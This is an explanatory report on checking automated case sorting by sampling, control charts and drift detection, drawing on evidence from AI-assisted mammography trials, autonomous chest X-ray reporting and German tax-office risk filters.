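If the cause is the currency fault, the office should search its records for every passed return with a foreign pension, including those from earlier months. This search is a targeted check, so the errors it finds belong in a list of corrections, not in the estimated miss rate.

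Such searches depend on records that organisations may not keep for long. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of monitoring for AI that reads chest X-rays, the platform kept the raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted the data from one site too late and could not reanalyse it.

Lowering the threshold would do little about the currency fault if the software is confident in its misreading. A better response is to send every return with a foreign pension to an officer until the supplier fixes the fault. If the office can't tell which returns are affected, it may have to pause all automatic handling.

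The ICO suggests preparing for this by having a fallback, agreeing how long it can be used while developers repair the system, and being ready to switch to manual or hybrid processing. It also expects a procedure for reviewing decisions again or overturning them. A fallback needs staff, since full review in the example means five times as much reading.

The page doesn't mention telling the people affected. Someone who paid too much tax because of the fault may not know they have anything to claim, so correcting cases only for those who complain would leave most of the harm uncorrected. The office should explain what went wrong and what it has corrected, including to people whose old assessments it can no longer change.

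### Detecting a change

An office that samples every month also has to decide when a bad month means something has changed. If it makes 160 checks a month and expects one miss on average, it has about an 8% chance of finding three or more by luck. If three misses trigger an investigation, the office will investigate about once a year even when nothing has changed.

Control charts help separate such chance variation from real change. According to *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*, Walter Shewhart developed them in the 1920s for industrial production, and hospitals now use them to monitor surgery. One kind, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, keeps a running score that rises with each bad outcome, falls with each good one and never drops below zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a set limit.

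*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. If θ₀ is the normal error rate and θ₁ is the rate that the chart should detect, the score changes by

log(θ₁ / θ₀) for each error, and

log((1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ₀)) for each correct case.

Suppose the normal miss rate is 0.625% and the office wants to know if it doubles. After rescaling, each miss adds 110 points and each clean case subtracts 1. The table shows approximate averages for two alarm limits, assuming 160 random checks a month from 8,000 passed cases.

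| Alarm limit | Time between false alarms | Delay after the miss rate doubles | Extra misses during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 points | 17 months | 3.3 months | 160 |
| 500 points | 7 years | 6.4 months | 320 |

The higher limit almost eliminates false alarms but doubles the number of extra misses before the office reacts. Checking more cases shortens the delay, but at the same limit, false alarms also come sooner. A hospital would probably accept more false alarms than a tax office dealing with small refunds.

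In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used CUSUM charts to watch for growing differences in error rates between groups of simulated patients. At their reference limit, the charts raised 27 false alarms and missed 8 real shifts. Both kinds of failure depended far more on which simulated patients the program had drawn than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one set of patients did not work reliably on another. An office should be wary of adopting a supplier's default limit.

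A chart can also signal a problem when the cases have changed but the system is as good as before. For example, if more self-employed people file in April, the miss rate may rise because their returns are harder. Risk-adjusted charts account for this by comparing each result with the error rate expected for that type of case.

An office that runs an ordinary test every month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) present such a test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. It raises an alarm when the average error since launch exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance, after allowing for uncertainty in both.

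An average since launch can respond slowly to changes, however. If the miss rate is 0.625% for two years and then doubles, the average will be only 0.94% after another two years.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the human checks needed by having a second model label the unchecked cases and using the human checks to correct its bias. Suppose the second model marks 1.5% of all passed cases as errors. In a random sample of 800, it marks 12, but people find 5. The office subtracts the difference, 7/800 or 0.875%, from 1.5% and gets an estimate of 0.625%. The correction works even if the second model is poor, but a poor model saves little or no work.

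### Why automatic monitoring isn't enough

Many monitoring tools avoid human checks by testing whether incoming cases differ from earlier ones, a change known as data drift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five such tools on census data over 30 simulated days with no drift. The population stability index, which is common in finance, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, but on only 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. Another tool almost never raised a false alarm, but it also missed nearly all the drift that Singh later introduced.

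Even a well-tuned drift detector can miss a rise in the model's errors if it monitors only the cases. For the simulated mental-health predictions in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), statistical tests found no significant change in the most important inputs, although the model's precision had deteriorated. A detector that used the true outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began if it received them immediately. When they arrived a month late, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

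Some tools instead estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that these estimates usually become too optimistic when the relationship between the data and the right answer changes, because the confidence scores are no longer calibrated. Random checks can reveal true outcomes sooner in a tax office, but in cancer screening even a careful second reading may not establish whether the patient has cancer.

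### Retraining on reviewed cases

Monitoring becomes harder when the office also uses reviewed cases to retrain the system. Suppose a new kind of fraud receives a score of 0.05 and so never reaches an officer. No example of it enters the training data, so nothing in that data would lead the retrained model to score it higher. The model may still improve on the kinds of errors it already flags, so the results from the review queue could look better every year.

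It would be worse to add the passed cases labelled "no error" just because nobody had corrected them. Each batch of 8,000 would include 50 misses labelled as correct. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested a related problem with an image classifier trained on too many pictures of dogs. The researchers repeatedly retrained it on a growing dataset that included its own labels. Its bias towards dogs grew more when it had labelled 80% of the new pictures than when it had labelled 50%. Passed cases also make up 80% of the intake in the 10,000-case example, although tax returns may behave differently from pictures of animals.

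Random checks limit this loop because they give the model correct labels for passed cases, which it would otherwise never learn from. If 2% of passed cases are checked, each checked case should count fifty times in training so that the sample represents them all. But with only about one miss in each month's sample, the model might need many months to learn a new pattern, and a rare pattern might never appear. Giving cases in suspicious groups a higher chance of selection would speed this up.

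*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes a similar use of chance in hospitals. The system would randomly withhold some of its alerts, and researchers would treat the outcome as unknown whenever clinicians overrode an alert. Only the model's predictions and chance would then determine which outcomes entered the evaluation. Likewise, a tax office should keep returns that staff opened after a complaint out of its random sample.

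Reviewers can also pass their own mistakes on to the model. In the example, they wrongly clear 90 target cases, and retraining on those decisions would teach the system to clear similar ones. The ICO lists this risk separately on its page and asks organisations to log reviewers' decisions and reasons and to test a sample of those decisions.

### What official guidance asks for

According to the ICO's page, organisations should write a test plan that states the criteria, the sampling method and size, the target accuracy, the acceptable tolerance and the checks that keep errors within it. They should also log overrides with reasons and report test results to senior management.

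The page gives no minimum sample or maximum error rate, which is reasonable because a hospital and a tax office need different ones. It also doesn't say which cases the sample should come from, which is a more serious gap. An organisation could document a large sample drawn entirely from flagged cases and still learn nothing about the cases the system should have flagged but didn't. "Accuracy" can also mislead, because in the example a system that passed every case would judge 95% of them correctly.

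*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes problems but does not set requirements. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and focuses mainly on generative AI. Participants wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction, which is close to what the ICO means by tolerances. They also reported a lack of reliable correct answers to test against, and some said it was unclear what to do when monitoring found an anomaly.

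The NIST report leaves open how often to monitor and how to balance automated monitoring with human checks. An office can use the tradeoff between delay and false alarms to help decide how often to monitor, but only after it has decided how many extra misses it can tolerate.

Many organisations may not have reached that point. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST has since announced plans to update its incident-response guidance and may add a part on malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. This part could cover a presorting system that passes the wrong cases without any security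 breach.

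## Evidence from medical imaging

Breast cancer screening is one of the few fields in which researchers have tested AI sorting on large numbers of real cases and then followed up the people who received an all-clear.

### Double reading

Breast screening programmes regularly invite women of certain ages for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues explain that in Sweden, if either reader sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the scan and decide whether to recall the woman for further examination or send her a letter saying she is healthy. Germany's system is similar, but a head radiologist joins the two readers for the discussion.

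Double reading, in which two readers review every case, still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from the German programme showing that screening detected about 70% to 72% of cancers from 2011 to 2016.

A programme can use AI scores to drop the second reading of low-risk scans, or it can replace one of the two radiologists with the software. Either way, a person still reads every scan, so this is full review with fewer readers. A case counts as passed without human review only if no one reads the scan. Evidence that one reader is enough therefore doesn't show that some scans can go unread.

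### The Swedish MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so the two groups should differ only by chance. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report its results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* for 105,934 women who attended four sites in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. They excluded 19 women from the analysis. Half of the women had ordinary double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.

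According to BiotechHunter's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, a copy of the trial's registration, one radiologist read each scan with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each scan with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas, then decided whether to recall the woman. They recalled women with scans in the highest-risk 1% by default, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Every scan had at least one reader, and according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% had only one.

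| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened than double reading did (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and needed 44% fewer readings. The radiologists made 181 readings for each cancer found, compared with 419 under double reading. They also recalled 83 more women, but 76 of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, so the number of false alarms hardly changed.

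The trial removed the second reader from most scans and also gave all the remaining readers scores and marks from the software. The result therefore shows that one radiologist with this software, plus a second for the riskiest scans, found more than two radiologists without it, not that one radiologist is as good as two. A hospital that adopted the sorting rule without the marks might not get the same result.

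### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, for example because a cancer that radiologists overlooked has grown until the woman notices a lump. Interval cancers provide a delayed check on the cases that screening cleared. Unlike a random second reading, this check doesn't depend on another radiologist recognising what the first one overlooked. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, calls the frequency of interval cancers a central measure of how effective a screening test is.

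In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compare women screened with and without AI over the following two years. There were 82 interval cancers with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000). The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

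The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. It did not show that AI lowers the rate, although AusDoc's news report *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the result that way. At the upper end of the confidence interval, AI would add about three interval cancers for every 10,000 women screened.

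The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in ten.

Sensitivity, here the share of known cancers that the whole screening process found, was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. The AI group also had 65 more known cancers in total, which needs explaining because random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years.

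Some of those 65 cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness. Chance may account for others. Sensitivity therefore rose mostly because screening found cancers that would not have become interval cancers, rather than because there were fewer interval cancers.

Not every interval cancer results from a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss patients with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). In a smaller review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists judged 8 of 46 interval cancers (17%) to be clear misses and found no sign of another 19 (41%) on the scans, even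 in hindsight.

Interval cancers that nobody could have seen at screening make it harder to detect a change in the quality of reading. If the Swiss share also applies to MASAI, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI were visible at screening. The trial could not rule out an 18% increase in all interval cancers, which might then mean almost 60% more overlooked cancers. The interval cancer count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that radiologists miss at one screening and find at the next.

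### The German PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists, not the researchers, chose for each scan whether to open it in ordinary software or in a viewer with AI. A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report from the AI viewer.

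The AI system, Vara MG, gives every scan a score between 0 and 1 and applies two thresholds. It tags scans below the lower threshold as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, and 57% of all scans received this tag. Scans above the upper threshold, about 1.5% of all scans, activate a safety net. The radiologist first reads the scan without help. If she finds nothing suspicious, an alert marks the area the software flagged, and she has to confirm or change her judgement. The remaining scans get no tag or alert.

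In the AI group, the alert appeared for 2,233 scans, and radiologists changed their judgement on 1,077 of them. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second reader might have caught some.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the comparison group, a difference that chance could explain.

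Two radiologists read each scan, including those tagged "normal", so PRAIM did not directly test using one reader or none. Radiologists did spend less time on scans tagged "normal", with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for scans without a tag or alert.

### When readers choose which scans to read with AI

Some radiologists in PRAIM used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged "normal" quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest. One reason was that, for part of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of a scan together, a feature that helps with suspicious cases. This switching gave the comparison group a disproportionate number of scans with cancer.

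For example, suppose two radiologists use the AI viewer for 80% of the tagged scans and 30% of the untagged scans. If there are 600 tagged and 400 untagged scans, the AI group receives 480 tagged and 120 untagged, while the comparison group receives 120 tagged and 280 untagged. Since cancers are mostly among the untagged scans, the comparison group would have a higher detection rate even if the AI made no difference.

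Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. Each scan in the AI group counts in proportion to the probability that radiologists would have read it without AI, and each scan in the comparison group in proportion to the probability that they would have read it with AI. In the example, this makes the groups equal:

tagged scans: 480 × 0.2 = 120 × 0.8 = 96

untagged scans: 120 × 0.7 = 280 × 0.3 = 84.

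The real calculation estimated these probabilities from the tag and from which radiologists read the scan. Weighting changed the results considerably. Without it, the AI group had a higher recall rate than the comparison group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), and the groups' detection rates were closer than after weighting (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000).

Weighting can balance only the factors that the researchers recorded. If radiologists also switched software because an untagged scan looked difficult, some bias would remain. Eisemann and colleagues tested for leftover bias with a placebo analysis, in which the AI should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so they could not exclude a moderate bias. They also had to replace their original analysis plan once they learned how the radiologists were working. Vara, which makes the software,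 is among the authors' employers. PRAIM is larger than MASAI and closer to everyday practice, but MASAI gives better evidence that the AI caused the increase in detection.

### What radiologists found among the "normal" scans

In the PRAIM study, radiologists read the scans that the software tagged "normal", so the results suggest how many cancers would be missed if they didn't. They found 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged scans, about one in 5,800, which was 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers found in the study. The true number in the tagged scans is probably higher, because cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will only appear later.

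Radiologists may also have examined the tagged scans less thoroughly. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged scans in the AI group and 2.3 in the comparison group. This is weak evidence, because the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers and are not adjusted for differences between the groups. But the direction of the difference is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no one had read the tagged scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and the reading workload would have fallen by 57%. In the unadjusted figures for the AI group, the programme would have missed 20 cancers and spared 1,885 healthy women a recall.

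The 16.7% increase in detection is relative to double reading without AI. If a programme kept the safety net but still read the tagged scans, the increase would be 17.6%. Leaving scans unread saves work and avoids false alarms but does not help find cancers. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study.

Interval cancers should show what the tag missed, but Eisemann and colleagues expect this to take two or three years of follow-up. The company updated the AI models three times during the 20-month study, so the follow-up results may describe models that are no longer in use.

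### Other evidence for fewer readers

Some screening programmes already use fewer readings. In the Danish capital region, only one experienced radiologist reads each of the lowest-risk mammograms, about 70% of the total, and the workload has fallen by a third, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from other changes in the same period. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a trial that also assigns one or two radiologists according to the AI's risk assessment.

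ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, tested software as a replacement for a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with an interval from 0% to 9%. AI alone found 2% fewer, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. The study used a paired design, in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI result and the researchers compared what different combinations of readers would have flagged. Scans that only the AI flagged went to a consensus conference, where people still decided whom to recall, so the AI-alone result does not show that screening can do without readers.

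Replacing one of two human readers with AI may save less than half of the reading time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used past NHS readings to estimate the effect of replacing the second reader. Initial readings by people fell by 46%, but the AI and the remaining reader disagreed more often, so readings to settle disagreements rose by 60%. Total reading time fell by 32%. The AI and one reader together found more cancers overall but missed 40 that two human readers had found, 35 of them high-risk.

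Which reader the software replaces may also matter. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a simulation with more than 249,000 Danish mammograms. Detection stayed the same when AI replaced the first reader, but sensitivity fell by 1.5% when it replaced the second. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reports that a prospective UK trial is now testing AI in place of the second reader, with 700,000 women at 30 screening sites.

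### AITIC and scans without a reader

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, comes closer to testing presorting in the strict sense. According to its registration, CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, the researchers wanted to know whether radiologists could read only the scans that the AI system Transpara scored above 7. They hoped this would cut the workload by more than half without worsening detection or recall.

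AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the workload fell by 63.6% with the AI strategy. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For every 1,000 women, the strategy therefore found one more cancer and caused about six more false alarms. Recalls rose despite fewer readings, although the PRAIM calculation might suggest that they would fall.

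In AITIC, every scan went through both ordinary double reading and the AI strategy, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). ScreenPoint makes Transpara, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the design is a sensible way to test the AI strategy safely, because the ordinary readers could find a visible cancer in a scan the software had cleared. The trial compares what each approach would have found, though cancers that both missed remain unknown until they cause symptoms or appear at a later screening.

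The evidence for leaving some mammograms unread comes from studies in which people read all of them. These studies can show quite well how the software would sort scans, but not how a screening programme would perform once nobody read the low-risk ones. Staff would then have to rely on spot checks and interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) to notice a fault in the sorting.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues note that in Sweden, a woman who mentions a symptom at her mammogram stays in the screening programme, and the radiologists can see what she reported. If no radiologist read the low-risk scans, a programme would need a separate rule to send such women to one.

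In a different kind of screening, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of software meant to be used without a specialist's review. The software checked 900 people with diabetes for eye damage. It detected 87.2% of cases, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without eye damage. Both results met the targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration.

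### Chest X-rays reported without a radiologist

Autonomous reporting goes further than anything in the mammography studies, because the software writes the final report on X-rays it classifies as normal and no radiologist looks at them. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has permission to work this way in the EU. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports that ChestLink received a CE mark, which indicates that a product complies with EU law. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* lists it as a Class IIb device. A hospital cannot infer from the mark what the miss rate will be among its own patients.

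A UK study compared ChestLink's output with clinicians' reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, the software classified 9,821 X-rays as normal, roughly a quarter of the number that clinicians considered normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of the 9,821 (4.3%), and the researchers judged the disagreement clinically significant in 15 (0.15%). Among the X-rays the software classified as normal, the miss rate is therefore about one in 23 if every reported abnormality counts, or one in 650 if only the clinically significant ones do. Both figures treat the clinicians' reports as correct, so they leave out abnormalities that the clinicians also missed.

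In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a Danish study, 1,100 of 1,529 patients had abnormal X-rays. The AI flagged 1,090 of them, a sensitivity of 99.1%, while the radiologists' original reports identified 72.3%. The AI also passed 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal.

Despite this excellent sensitivity, 10 of the 130 passed X-rays were abnormal, a miss rate of 7.7%. Only one of the 10 was critical. The miss rate was high because most of these patients were ill, the reverse of the 10,000-case example. The benefit was also modest, because the 120 correctly passed X-rays were only 7.8% of the total.

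Hospitals could pass more X-rays with a different threshold. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a later Danish study that used a commercial tool outside its approved purpose. The study found that the tool made no more critical misses than radiologists did. Its lead researcher, Louis Plesner, told RSNA that hospitals could use the method to report more than half of normal X-rays, or over 20% of all X-rays at his hospital. He wanted a prospective test of one of the thresholds before recommending wide use.

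*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviewed studies of software that classifies chest X-rays on its own and found an average sensitivity of 97.8%. The software could handle an average of 42.3% of X-rays alone, but this share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because some studies examined the general population and others examined patients more likely to be ill. In the review's example with more than half a million X-rays, the share was 54.8%. A hospital therefore can't infer its own savings from the average.

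### Cancers that might never cause harm

Screening can detect cancers that would never have made the woman ill, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Treating these cancers harms her without any benefit. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so.

PRAIM gives some support to this concern. With AI, detection of these early cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for more than half of the overall increase. Detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, and chance could explain that difference. Detection of the most aggressive grade of invasive cancer fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000, though this is one of many subgroup comparisons.

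MASAI's results are more reassuring. Only 23 of the 76 additional cancers were in situ, and about half of those were high-grade, a more serious form. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

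This reply is plausible but not conclusive, because a small cancer that has not spread may be a dangerous one caught early or one that would have stayed small. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, none of MASAI's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds could help settle the question. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next rounds. If it finds many harmless ones, the surplus of 65 cancers would largely remain.

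Finding a harmless cancer in one woman does not make up for missing a dangerous one in another. This matters for presorting because a programme might use the extra cancers it finds to justify leaving other scans unread.

### Other scanners and other populations

MASAI tested one AI program in one part of Sweden, so its results may not apply elsewhere. In The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*, Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian company that sells radiology AI, argues that India has no organised national screening and much more varied equipment. He has a commercial interest in local alternatives, but the differences he describes are relevant.

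PRAIM partly addresses this objection. It included 119 radiologists and used mammography machines from five manufacturers, and estimated detection rose by 12% to 23% in every subgroup by age, breast density and screening round. But the subgroup estimates were imprecise, and all the sites belonged to the same national programme.

Ordinary practice also differs between countries with organised screening. Under double reading without AI, radiologists recalled 1.9% of women in MASAI, 3.8% in PRAIM and 4.8% in AITIC. A threshold that suits one of these programmes may produce too many recalls or missed cancers in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran the software on current scans at NHS sites, the data had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. A programme can catch such a shift early by running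 the software alongside ordinary double reading before removing any readers, as AITIC did.

### Loss of skill

Radiologists who rely on AI may become worse at reading scans without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which the share of examinations without AI that found such growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. The review treats the result as an early signal that needs testing.

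AI can still improve results while it is running. The same review describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients might therefore be better off overall even if doctors lost some skill. But they would lose that benefit when the software failed, and a hospital that falls back on full review needs radiologists who can still read every scan on their own.

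MASAI and PRAIM did not measure how well radiologists read without AI after months of using it. A programme could measure this by showing radiologists seeded cases without AI output.

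## Evidence from tax returns and visa applications

A cancer that screening misses often causes symptoms later, so hospitals can eventually find errors in their sorting. But a tax office may never discover that it paid a wrong refund, because the taxpayer has no reason to complain. Authorities that let software pass cases therefore depend more on their own spot checks. Germany's income tax system and Canada's visitor visa system organise these checks differently. In both, an official can open a file and still leave part of it to the software, so the number of files officials handle overstates how much they review.

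### How German tax offices sort returns

*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the court of audit of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes the risk management system that German tax offices use for income tax returns. A filter checks the figures for signs that the state might lose tax. If it finds nothing worth checking, the computer can issue the assessment without any official seeing what the return contains. If it finds something, such as a kind of income the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure far from last year's, it sends a note to the official handling the return.

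Officials are generally supposed to deal only with these notes, so they can miss an error elsewhere in the return. Because the return counts as flagged, an office that looked for misses only among passed returns would never count such an error.

Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung), which dates from a 2016 reform, sets minimum conditions for this kind of sorting. Tax offices must select enough cases at random, and officials must review them comprehensively. Officials must also review whatever the system flags and be able to pick other cases for comprehensive review themselves. The authorities must regularly evaluate whether the system achieves its purpose.

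This is close to selective review with spot checks, and the law sensibly provides for both random and targeted checks. In random checks, officials must look beyond the items the filter has flagged. Otherwise they would have nothing to check in a return that the filter passed, since it has no flagged items.

The law does not define "sufficient". Rhineland-Palatinate's state tax office cut its random quota from 3% to 2% from the 2018 tax year, matching the other states. The state's tax offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so the number of random cases fell from about 39,000 to about 26,000. That is still plenty for estimating an overall error rate, if officials recognise the errors.

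Officials would have reviewed some of these 26,000 returns anyway. The state tax office told the auditors that officials reviewing a random case should include any notes from the filter, so the random sample also contains flagged returns. If 18% of returns pass the filter, as in Baden-Württemberg in 2025, only about 4,700 of the random cases provide evidence about returns that officials would not otherwise review.

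### What the auditors found

The auditors examined 1,164 assessments from four tax offices, including 488 the system selected at random. They found deficiencies in 293 of the 488, or 60%. Officials had not checked the random cases more widely or deeply than ordinary flagged returns, for which they only had to deal with the filter's notes. The state was meeting its quota, but officials often didn't carry out the comprehensive review that the quota was supposed to trigger.

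The auditors' figure of 60% covers both mistakes in law that had changed the tax or could have, and cases where officials had not properly established the facts, so it does not mean that 60% of the assessments were wrong. Overall, the offices had set the tax on the 488 assessments more than €175,000 too low, an average of about €360 each. They had also not adequately checked almost €2.1 million in declared amounts. The auditors do not explain how they chose the assessments, so these results may not be typical of the whole state.

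The checks were poor partly because taxpayers now keep most of their receipts at home and send them only on request. A comprehensive review should therefore often start with a letter asking for documents, but officials made enquiries of any kind in only one case in five. Even when a claim looked doubtful, they didn't check simple facts such as the distance from the taxpayer's home to work or the number of working days in the year.

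The national rules gave little guidance because they called only for an in-depth check. The auditors wanted the state tax office to require officials to request the necessary documents, record their reasoning and ignore no error, however small the amount. They also wanted it to rule out "credible and plausible" as the standard. Under these rules, officials would make a fresh decision on the cases they check instead of only judging plausibility.

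Poor records made the problem worse. In almost 40% of the cases the auditors examined, the tax office had not correctly recorded what the taxpayer had declared. Officials often entered figures under the wrong code, and they did not mark their own changes. This can distort the filter's results, which partly depend on comparisons with earlier years. It also makes the override rate unreliable, because an unmarked correction looks like the taxpayer's own figure.

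Groups of federal and state officials use data from the random cases to decide which risk rules to change and which undetected risks to cover. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz concluded that Rhineland-Palatinate could not guarantee reliable data for these national decisions. If officials overlook an error in a random case, the case counts as evidence that the filter was right to pass it. Rhineland-Palatinate also based its own analysis mainly on the average extra tax from the random checks. An average of €50 could come from many small errors or a few large ones, and officials can't tell from it which rule to change.

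The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of the audited cases before it trained its staff, and that they were now changing more of the randomly selected returns. More changes are a good sign, but they don't show how many errors officials still overlook. The auditors accepted that the state had begun to make the reviews more thorough, but said it had not met the demands for specific instructions, more involvement by managers and detailed study of individual random cases.

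The auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate noted that auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had reported matching findings in 2018 and 2019. These audits are all several years old, so they are better evidence of how a legal duty to spot-check can fail than of how German tax offices work today.

Kube (2021), in *Steuer 4.0*, a lecture on digital tax administration, notes that officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return. At 20 minutes each, the old 3% quota would have taken 13,000 hours a year. With the quota cut to 2%, the same hours would allow 30 minutes per return. Checking fewer returns for longer would be a good trade for an office whose officials rarely ask for a receipt, but only if the officials got the extra time.

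### How much is automatic, and how much is AI

Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) records an exchange between state parliament members and the finance ministry. The members understood the finance minister to have said that AI systems already handled 18% of income tax returns. The ministry answered that 18% was the share of cases that went through fully automatically in 2025, and that the process used no AI. Staff used AI only for tasks such as research, summaries and translation.

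Officials therefore had some part in the other 82% of returns. But they may have checked only one or two flagged items on many of these, so 82% is an upper limit on the share that anyone reviewed in full.

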